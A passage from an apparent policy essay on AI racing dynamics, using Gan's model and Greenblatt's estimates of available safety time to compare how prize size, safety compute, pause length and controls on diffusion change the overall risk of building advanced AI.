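The racing risk also depends on the size of the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, so racing isn't in the racers' own interest. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value lowers the racing risk from 75 to 49 percent. Convincing governments and companies that they could survive coming second could therefore make the exit considerably safer, though the claim would have to be true, or at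 least believable.

Better safety work doesn't remove the pressure to race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to accept safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs race faster, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

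### Slowing diffusion instead

A rising yearly risk is also a reason to try to limit the rise. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time for safety work different levels of political will might provide. A leading company acting mostly alone might have two to nine months. The US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might secure about ten.

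The next table combines these times with Bostrom's rates of safety progress, for a system that already exists and has a launch risk of 50 percent. It compares two cases, one where the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and grows at 10 percent a year, and one where controls on diffusion hold it at 0.1 percent a year.

| Time for safety work (illustration) | Exit risk at the end | Overall chance of success if the hazard grows | If controls hold it at 0.1% a year |
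|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 41% | 59% | 59% |
| 9 months | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 years | 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 10 years | 19% | 68% | 80% |

Controlling the spread of AI makes no difference to a pause of a few months, but it determines whether a ten-year pause is worthwhile. If the hazard keeps growing, ten years of safety work achieves no more than nine months would, because the increase in outside danger offsets everything researchers gain. The long pause is the best plan in the table if controls hold the hazard down.

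This reply to the argument for haste holds only if the controls work for the whole pause and safety research keeps progressing during the extra years. If a pause of that length can't be enforced, a shorter one is better. If researchers make no progress after the first year or two, even perfect controls only postpone the same risk.

Some measures would slow the race but also speed up diffusion. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model leaves out that foreign developers could read the findings too. So could anyone hoping to build a dangerous system cheaply. Openness looks attractive if most of the danger comes from a few labs racing towards the exit, but it makes waiting more dangerous if most of the danger comes from the number of people who can use what the labs have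 already built.
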